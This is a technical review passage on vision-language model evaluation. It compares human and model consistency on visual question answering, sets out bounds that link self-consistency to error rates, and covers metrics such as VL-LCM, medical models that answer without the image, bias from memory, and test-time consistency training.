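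*MM-R3* reports a human consistency score of 95.0% on a task in which the image changed but the question stayed the same. Chou and colleagues hid an object in each of 100 photographs in three ways, with lines, a shape or a patch of color, making 300 masked images. For each image, they asked people, "What kind of object is in the masked region?" The score therefore doesn't show how consistently people would answer a reworded question.

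| | Accuracy | Consistency across the three masks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini | 55.3% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 49.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 27.9% | 82.4% |

People were about 11 points more accurate than Gemini but more than twice as consistent. A person who infers from the surroundings that the hidden object is a bench will make the same guess whatever covers it, even if that guess is wrong. People's 66.0% accuracy is an underestimate, because the scoring rule requires the exact recorded word. On a looser measure of similarity to the recorded answer, people averaged 82.0 out of 100.

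BLIP-2, which ran at a temperature of 0, comes closest to human consistency but names the right object much less often.

### How viewing conditions change human accuracy

Most VQA benchmarks are published with no human baseline, or with few details of how it was measured. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the reports that introduced 101 VQA benchmarks. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline and another 28 gave one without the number of participants. Only one report stated a time limit for its human annotators, and only one stated the screen resolution.

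To see how much such details matter, they ran their own experiment on 960 questions, 96 from each of ten existing benchmark sets. They cut the options for every question to the right answer and one wrong one. They varied how long people saw the image and whether people saw the question beforehand. In every condition, a patterned mask replaced the image, and the question then appeared with its options. The table gives the results from the main test, which 100 people took online, answering 240 questions each.

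| Condition | Time to view the image | When the question appeared | Accuracy | Average share of people giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% | 76.5% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% | 78.0% |
| Free viewing | As long as they liked | After the image | 75.8% | 81.9% |
| Guided search | As long as they liked | Before and after | 81.0% | 85.6% |

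Of the study's 153 participants, 20 took the test in person, and another 33 answered 192 of the questions with all the original options.

People can grasp the gist of a scene in 80 milliseconds, but that is usually too short for them to move their eyes. After a glimpse that short, one of six people correctly answered a question from Winoground, a benchmark of similar captions and pictures. All five people in guided search answered it correctly. The gap between the two conditions averaged 14 points, but it was 24.4 on RealWorldQA and 6.7 on SugarCrepe, another set of caption questions.

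Which models score higher than people depends on the condition in which people are tested. Kang and colleagues gave the same questions to 20 models, and 13 of them scored higher than people did after a glimpse, but only six scored higher than people did in guided search. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest with 93.5%, followed by GPT-6 Luna with 88.4%. A comparison with a single human score could therefore place seven of these models above or below people, depending on the test condition, which benchmark reports rarely mention.

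The human scores here are averages of individual answers, without a vote to raise them, so the 81.0% isn't directly comparable with the human accuracies in CARETS. The experiment doesn't measure anyone's self-consistency, since each participant saw each question in only one condition. But it provides a rough check on the earlier example of workers who are each right 85% of the time. In guided search, an average of 85.6% of participants gave the most common answer, though this share tends to be a little high with only four to nine people per question.

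The number of options also affects accuracy. On the 192 questions that people answered in both formats, accuracy in guided search was 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the original options, which averaged four. Most of that drop comes from the lower chance of guessing correctly. Rescaled for guessing, the scores are 0.47 with two options and 0.44 with the original options. After a glimpse, the rescaled scores are 0.18 and 0.21.

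People can do better than they did in guided search. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs, the published human score is 98.95%, but participants reached only 60.6%. They couldn't zoom in, and the largest image was 6.7 inches wide. For one V* question, 13 of the 14 models that read the image and question together chose the right answer, while at most two of five people did in any condition. On Winoground, people reached 87.5% in guided search, much closer to the published score of 89.5%.

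Knowing the question in advance raised people's accuracy by 5.2 points when they had unlimited time and by 1.8 points when they had 80 milliseconds, though the latter effect was barely distinguishable from zero. Most models do worse when the question comes before the image, which seems to contradict this result, but the two experiments differ in ways that rule out a direct comparison.

In the model experiments, the question appeared once, either before or after the image. In *HumanVQA*, every participant saw the question after the image, and those in guided search also saw it before. The nearest equivalent for a model is a prompt with the question on both sides of the image. Repeating the question also helped the models that Abhinandan and colleagues tested, so people and models may benefit from it in much the same way.

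People also had to rely on memory, because the mask hid the image before the final question appeared. Those who hadn't seen the question beforehand had to recall details they might not have noticed. A model that reads the question last can still use the whole image. Knowing the question beforehand therefore helps people look at the right spot and also remember what they saw there, which models don't need help with.

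Asking a model to imitate people is not a substitute for testing people. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer in a given viewing condition, such as after a glimpse of 80 milliseconds. The instructions changed between 9% and 60% of the models' answers, but each model's accuracy varied by at most three points between conditions, compared with 14 for people. The changed answers were no closer to the answers people gave in the condition described.

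### Questions with misleading details

People tend to answer the question they think someone meant to ask, while a model may answer the literal one. Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles* with the older models GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaVA-7B. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, under which speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear and say no more than necessary.

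In one experiment, the models added a true but unnecessary detail to existing questions, so that "Are the cat's eyes open?" became "Are the gray cat's eyes open?" Crowd workers checked that each added detail left the answer unchanged and corrected those that didn't. Accuracy on yes/no and counting questions fell by an average of 4.8% for Claude and 13.3% for LLaVA, with the other two models in between.

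The study can't show that people are unaffected by such details, because the checking removed the questions that confused them. The same is true of the group's earlier study, *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025). In that study, workers answered the modified questions, and the researchers tested the models on the ones where the workers' answers matched the answers to the original questions.

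In a second experiment, the models added details that were likely to be false to the questions without seeing the image. Three workers answered each question without being warned that it might contain a mistake. A question about a woman holding a donut became "Is the woman holding a blue donut with her hands?" The workers answered "yes" and GPT-4o answered "no". The workers also said "yes" and GPT-4o said "no" when a question about tater tots on a tray was changed to ask about tater tots under the tray.

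The overall results for yes/no questions appear to show the same difference:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLaVA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model agreed when people said "no" | 88.8% | 89.5% | 92.4% | 86.1% |
| Model agreed when people said "yes" | 62.8% | 48.4% | 51.1% | 45.1% |
| Model agreed overall, including counting questions | 83.5% | 80.8% | 83.9% | 77.4% |

Shah, Balaji and colleagues conclude that models reason more literally and say "no" when a question is only partly true, while people may say "yes" if the true part seems to matter more. Their examples fit this conclusion, but the table gives it little support. Each model's overall rate is what it would be if people had answered "no" to about four in five of the questions, though this is approximate because the overall rate includes 42 counting questions. People therefore rejected most of the altered questions,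 as a literal reader would. A program that always said "no" would have agreed with them about 79% of the time, more often than LLaVA did and only about five points less often than Claude.

The models didn't say "no" much more often than people did, either. By the same figures, GPT-4o said "yes" to about 22% of the questions and people to about 20%. They mostly disagreed about which questions to answer "yes". When "yes" is the rarer answer, even two equally literal respondents who make occasional errors will agree less often on "yes" than on "no".

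GPT-4o kept its original answer to only about 43% of the questions after a false detail was added, while each of the other models kept its answer to more than 60%. Yet GPT-4o agreed with people almost as often as Claude did, and more often than any other model when people said "yes". This suggests that people did not mostly ignore the false details, because GPT-4o would then probably have agreed with them least.

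People who accepted a false detail may have understood what the question meant despite the mistake, or they may not have noticed the mistake. Someone who overlooks the word "blue" gives the same answer as someone who decides that the color doesn't matter. Asking people afterward whether anything in the question was wrong would distinguish the two cases.

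## Whether consistency predicts correct answers

A tester can see that two answers conflict without knowing which one is right, so consistency is easier to measure than accuracy. If it also predicted accuracy, researchers could evaluate models on unlabeled images. Part of the relationship between consistency and accuracy follows from logic, and the rest has to be measured in experiments.

### What a contradiction proves

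Suppose each question has exactly one right answer. Two answers that contradict each other cannot both be right, so every inconsistent pair contains at least one error. Since a pair has two answers,

error rate ≥ (1 − self-consistency)/2.

LXMERT was self-consistent on 28% of the CARETS negation pairs, which means that at least 36% of its answers were wrong. Its actual error rate was 47.7%.

On pairs of yes/no questions, the error rate also has an upper limit of (1 + self-consistency)/2, because self-consistency is at least |2 × accuracy − 1|.

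| Self-consistency on yes/no pairs | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 28% | 36% | 64% |
| 60% | 20% | 80% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

A low score therefore reveals more about accuracy than a high one. A perfectly consistent model could be right about everything or nothing.

With more than two versions of a question, the limit can be tighter. Only one answer is right, so a model cannot have been right more often than it gave its most common answer. Its accuracy over a set of questions is therefore at most the average share of versions on which it gave its most common answer. The small model that chose position A in all four rotations of the power-failure question gave four different answers, so at most one of them was right.

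These limits don't hold when a question has several acceptable answers, such as "white" and "tan", or when the two versions differ in meaning. If a share f of the pairs are faulty in either way, the guaranteed minimum error rate drops to (1 − self-consistency − f)/2. When people's majority answers to the two versions conflict, as on some CARETS pairs, the question itself may be faulty.

Consistency is strictly necessary only for perfect accuracy, although researchers often call it necessary but not sufficient for correct answers. Of two imperfect models, the less consistent one can easily be more accurate.

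### Deciding when to trust an answer

The limits above describe a whole test, while a user usually wants to know whether to trust one answer. Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, studied this for models that a user can query but not inspect. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the question and record its answer.
2. Give the image and that answer to a small second model, which writes a new question that should have the same answer.
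3. Ask the first model the new question.
4. Repeat with up to five new questions, and count how often the answer stays the same.

The method resembles the cycle-consistency training of Shah and colleagues, but it doesn't change the model. The new questions are often not rewordings. For example, the second model generated both "where is the surfboard?" and "what is the man surfing on?" for the answer "water".

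Khan and Fu tested ALBEF, BLIP and the larger BLIP-2, all of which are now old. On all three datasets, BLIP was more accurate on the questions where its answer stayed the same more often. The relationship was weakest on AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote to fool models.

In Khan and Fu's figures for OK-VQA, a dataset that requires outside knowledge, BLIP's own confidence (the probability it gives its top answer) predicts correct answers better than consistency does. BLIP gave the same answer to all five new questions in about 40% of cases, and between 40% and 45% of those answers were wrong. Among the 40% of answers in which BLIP was most confident, only 30% were wrong. At an error rate of 20%, keeping only the five-out-of-five cases and ranking them by confidence would answer about 18% of all the questions, compared with 25% for confidence alone. Requiring all five answers to match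 probably discards many good answers because the second model wrote a poor question.

Agreement is still useful when a commercial service doesn't report probabilities. It also ranks questions differently from confidence, so a better way of combining the two might predict correct answers better than either alone.

Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, compared three signals for deciding whether to trust a VLM's answer: the probability of its words, its stated confidence, and agreement among its answers. To measure agreement, they generated one answer at temperature 0 and ten more at temperature 1, then had a small language model judge how many of the ten matched the first. They trusted the first answer if the share that matched was above a threshold set on separate questions. Their main score, alignment, is the share of questions on which they trusted a correct answer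 or distrusted a wrong one.

In one study, agreement often gave the highest alignment. For LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL2, it did far better than asking the models how sure they were, which made them overconfident.

However, alignment can be high simply because a model is usually wrong, since a user who never trusts it will then usually decide correctly. Ding and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 include the case of a user who never trusts the model, because it abandoned every answer when they told it they thought the answer was wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL, such a user's score can be estimated from the model's accuracy.

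| Model and method | Dyn-VQA | Visual7W | MMMU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, trust nothing | 90.0% | 58.0% | 67.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, agreement on the same question | 89.8% | 70.8% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, trust nothing | 81.5% | 56.2% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, agreement on the same question | 54.5% | 57.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, agreement across rewordings | 80.3% | 56.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, agreement with two other models | 82.1% | 63.2% | 58.0% |

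For LLaVA-1.5, agreement beat the trivial rule only on Visual7W, which consists of basic questions about photographs. Agreement was no better than the rule on the two harder sets, where the model was right less than a third of the time.

Dyn-VQA questions need knowledge and several steps of reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL tended to give the same wrong answer each time it was asked the same question, so trusting its repeated answers on Dyn-VQA was much worse than trusting none. Rewording the question exposed many of these errors. Among the agreement methods, comparing Qwen2.5-VL's answers with those of the other two models worked best. A model is likely to repeat its own mistakes, but other models may not make them.

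### Ranking models without correct answers

Consistency might be more useful for comparing models than for judging single answers. Gu and colleagues propose a score for this, the Vision-Language Logical Consistency Metric (VL-LCM), which compares a model's choice from a list with its answers to separate yes/no questions about each option. It uses three quantities for each option k:

- choice(k) is the probability that the model picks k from the list.
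- yes(k) is the probability that it answers "yes" when asked separately whether k is right.
- others(k) is 1 minus the highest yes-probability among the other options.

The model should accept the right option and reject the rest, so the score combines yes(k) and others(k), then compares the result with the choice:

joint(k) = √(yes(k) × others(k))

VL-LCM = the highest value of √(choice(k) × joint(k)) over all options.

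Suppose a model is shown a van and asked to choose between "van", "truck" and "bus", and it gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Asked about each label separately, it says "yes" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. For "van", joint is √(0.9 × 0.6) = 0.73, where 0.6 is the probability that the model doesn't say "yes" to "truck", and VL-LCM is √(0.80 × 0.73) = 0.77. If the probability of "yes" to "truck" were 0.95 instead, VL-LCM would fall to 0.41. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that wrongly chose "truck", with the probabilities for "van" and "truck" swapped, would also score 0.77.

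Gu and colleagues calculated VL-LCM for the 11 open VLMs they had tested on NegBench and checked how well it correlated with two measures that, unlike VL-LCM, use the correct answers. These were multiple-choice accuracy and F1, the harmonic mean of that accuracy and the accuracy on the separate yes/no questions. The table gives the correlations, along with the accuracy a user would get by picking the model with the highest VL-LCM.

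| Test | Correlation with list accuracy | Correlation with F1 | List accuracy of the model with the highest VL-LCM | Highest list accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegBench, COCO | 0.83 | 0.96 | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| NegBench, VOC2007 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 84.1% | 95.4% |
| ConBench | 0.55 | 0.95 | 70.8% | 76.5% |
| MMMU | 0.54 | 0.92 | 54.9% | 57.7% |

The correlations between VL-LCM and F1 are very high, but much of that comes from how the two scores are calculated. Both use the same probabilities, and both fall if a model says "yes" to several options or answers differently in the two formats. A model with a high F1 must give the right option a high probability in both formats, so it can hardly have a low VL-LCM. A model that is consistently wrong could have a high VL-LCM and a low F1, but few of the 11 models seem to have been like this.

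The correlation with list accuracy is a fairer test, but list accuracy and VL-LCM are still not independent, because both use the choice probabilities. On ConBench and MMMU, which require more reasoning and knowledge, the correlation is about 0.55. With only 11 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.86.

The score can still help a user without labels choose a model. On all four tests, the model with the highest VL-LCM was 4 to 26 points more accurate than the average model. On VOC2007, however, it was 11 points less accurate than the best model.

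Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a biased model can be consistent about a wrong answer. They also checked how often the consistent option is the right one, by dividing the score for the right option alone by VL-LCM. Where a model's average VL-LCM on a test was above 0.3, this ratio averaged 90.6%, so the models were mostly consistent about correct answers. This is the best evidence for the metric, but it comes mainly from the easier tests, because only two of the 11 models averaged above 0.3 on MMMU.

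### Consistent answers that ignore the image

A model can easily be consistent across rewordings if it doesn't use the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, looked for this in medical VLMs that answer yes/no questions about chest X-rays. They asked each question in its original wording and several others, then once more without the image. They called an answer "dangerous" if it stayed the same across all wordings and without the X-ray.

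They tested MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model, before and after training them to give the same answer when a question is reworded. The table gives the results on PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays.

| Model | Questions with at least one changed answer | "Dangerous" answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 81.7% | 9.1% | 42.3% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers trained | 43.6% | 53.8% | 71.7% |
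| MedGemma-4B, all layers trained | 23.8% | 60.7% | 41.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 1.5% | 98.5% | 82.6% |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained | 25.4% | 44.7% | 61.7% |

LLaVA-Rad was almost perfectly consistent, had the highest accuracy and was confident in its answers. But the correct answer was "yes" for 81% of the PadChest questions, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been nearly as accurate. Removing the X-ray changed fewer than 1% of LLaVA-Rad's answers.

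Training for consistency can make a model less accurate. Training all of MedGemma's layers instead of five nearly halved the share of questions with changed answers, but lowered accuracy by 30 points. By contrast, training made LLaVA-Rad less consistent on PadChest but more dependent on the image.

Across the ten combinations of model and dataset, the share of questions whose answers changed had a correlation of −0.89 with the share of "dangerous" answers. This exaggerates the relationship, because only consistent answers can be "dangerous". A model that changes its answer to 81.7% of the questions can give "dangerous" answers to at most 18.3%. If we instead use the share of consistent answers that ignored the image, the correlation weakens to about −0.57. Ten data points are too few to tell whether that weaker correlation is real.

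The label "dangerous" is also too broad. Suppose a model reads every X-ray perfectly but guesses "yes" when it has no image. On PadChest, removing the image would change only the 19% of its answers that were "no", so the other 81% would count as dangerous. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend flagging any model above 50%, which would include this one. LLaVA-Rad's 98.5% is well above 81%, so the finding about that model still holds. LLaVA-Rad also scored 65.4% on MIMIC-CXR, where the correct answers were balanced and a perfect model would score about 50%, although that test had only 78 questions.

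Sadanandan and Behzadan regard consistency as necessary but not sufficient for safety, since contradictory answers can also harm patients. They recommend always running the same questions without the image. They also suggest rewarding consistency only when the answer differs from the one the model gives without the image. That might discourage guessing, but it would not reward a model that used the X-ray to reach a correct answer it would also have guessed without it.

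### Consistent answers from memory

A model may also answer from what it knows about the subject of the picture. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo, and asked models to count the legs or stripes. They tested the 2025 commercial models Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

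On unaltered pictures, all five models were right every time. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the number the researchers expected them to give from memory, such as four legs for a puma. People working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96%.

Repeating each experiment five times changed the average accuracy by less than one point. Most of the individual answers must have stayed the same too. Vo and colleagues asked models to count the legs of animals whose number of legs had been altered, using two wordings, "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." The models were right only 2.1% of the time, and 94% of their wrong answers were the normal number of legs. The normal number therefore made up about 92% of all their answers, so they gave it in response to both wordings at least 84% of the time.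 This means they were at least 84% consistent while being only about 2% accurate.

Switching to yes/no questions did not help either. When Vo and colleagues asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models wrongly said "yes" for about three quarters of the altered pictures. Telling the models to double-check their answers raised their counting accuracy by only 2.7 points.

Rewording or repeating a question can't expose this kind of error, because the error comes from what the model has learned and doesn't depend on the wording. These pictures were designed to contradict what the models had learned. On ordinary pictures, relying on that learning produced consistent answers that were always right. Agreement between answers indicates that a model strongly favors one answer, but whether that answer is correct depends on how typical the picture is.

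### Making answers agree

If inconsistency caused wrong answers, removing it should raise accuracy. Chou, Chandhok and colleagues tested this in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*. Separately for each test question, they gave a model several versions of the question and updated its weights in typically one to four small steps to make its answers agree. The method does not use the correct answers. It minimizes a weighted sum of two losses, which are measures of error.

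The agreement loss compares the probabilities that the model gives to each possible word. For each version of the question, the researchers average the model's scores for each word over the whole answer and convert the averages into probabilities. They then compare every two versions, p and q, using cross-entropy in both directions:

CE(p, q) + CE(q, p), where CE(p, q) = −Σ p(word) × log q(word).

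Cross-entropy is lowest when both versions put all their probability on the same word, so this loss rewards certainty as well as agreement. Averaging over the answer also discards word order.

For the consensus loss, the researchers group written answers that are spelled at least 85% alike, take the most frequent answer from the largest group, and train the model to give that answer to every version of the question. The loss is the average cross-entropy between the consensus answer and the model's predictions.

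The table gives results on the rewording task from *MM-R3* and, in the last row, on a task that changes the image's visual style. Each model went through two update steps per question.

| Model and task | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, rewording | 49.2% | 83.4% | 42.9% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, rewording | 65.8% | 90.4% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
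| InternVL3, rewording | 46.9% | 71.3% | 43.5% | 44.7% |
| Idefics2, rewording | 64.5% | 64.5% | 53.2% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL, restyled images | 61.7% | 98.3% | 21.1% | 22.6% |

LLaVA-NeXT's consistency rose by 34 points, but its accuracy rose by less than two. On restyled images, Qwen2-VL became almost perfectly consistent while still getting more than three quarters of its answers wrong. Similarly, retraining LXMERT on CARETS questions more than tripled its consistency on negation without changing its GQA accuracy.

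In a separate experiment with LLaVA-NeXT, the consensus loss produced most of the gain in consistency on reworded questions. Consistency rose from 52.3% to 52.9% with the agreement loss alone, to 85.6% with the consensus loss alone, and to 90.2% with both. The method therefore behaves much like a majority vote, which can replace right answers with wrong ones as well as wrong answers with right ones.

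Chou and colleagues give examples of the model becoming consistently right and consistently wrong after the updates. For a road sign, it first answered "13th street", "roundabout" and "roundabout", and after the updates it correctly answered "roundabout" each time. Shown a television studio in four visual styles, it first described a living room twice, an office once and a studio once. After the updates it described a living room all four times.

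To check that the models were not merely learning the test's wordings, Chou and colleagues also ran the updates on separately generated versions and then tested on the originals. LLaVA-NeXT's consistency still rose to 77.8%, with an accuracy of 43.4%. Qwen2-VL's consistency rose by less, to 84.7%, but its accuracy rose by more, from 66.7% to 73.4%. A stronger model's majority answers are more often right, which may explain Qwen2-VL's larger gain in accuracy.

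### Using related questions to find a fault

A contradiction can also help a tester find out what went wrong. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, a model that picks one option from a list may then answer "yes" to exactly one option, to several, or to none. Several suggests that the model answers "yes" too readily, while none suggests that it only chose the least bad option. On NegBench's COCO photographs, models with higher VL-LCM scores generally answered "yes" to several options less often.

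Changing the picture reveals errors that come from memory better than changing the question does. In tests by Vo and colleagues, the background around the altered objects prompted many of the models' answers. When they removed or replaced it, average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of expected wrong answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

Vo and colleagues then tried to find where LLaVA-OneVision, a small open VLM, lost the information. They trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the model's internal values.

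| Source of the answer | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the output of the image encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Classifier on the last layer of the language model | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| The VLM's own answers | 49.7% | 65.5% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |

A classifier could still recover the number of legs from the model's last layer, but the model answered "four" for nearly every animal. The fault therefore lay mostly in how the model turned that information into an answer. The classifier was trained on thousands of images for this one task, so its success shows that the information was present but not that it was easy to use. Memory can't be the whole explanation either, because the model was right only 65.5% of the time on rectangles, where memory wouldn't favor four over five.

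A tester who can't see a model's internal values can get some of the same information by asking linked questions. For example, the tester could show the model a picture of a toy built from colored blocks, ask how many blocks there are of each color, and then ask which color is the most common. If the second answer contradicts the first, the tester can give the model its own counts in writing and ask again. If the model now names the right color, it can compare numbers but has trouble getting them from the picture when the question doesn't ask for them. If it still names the wrong color, it is failing at the comparison. If its answers agree but the counts are wrong, only someone who knows the correct counts will notice.
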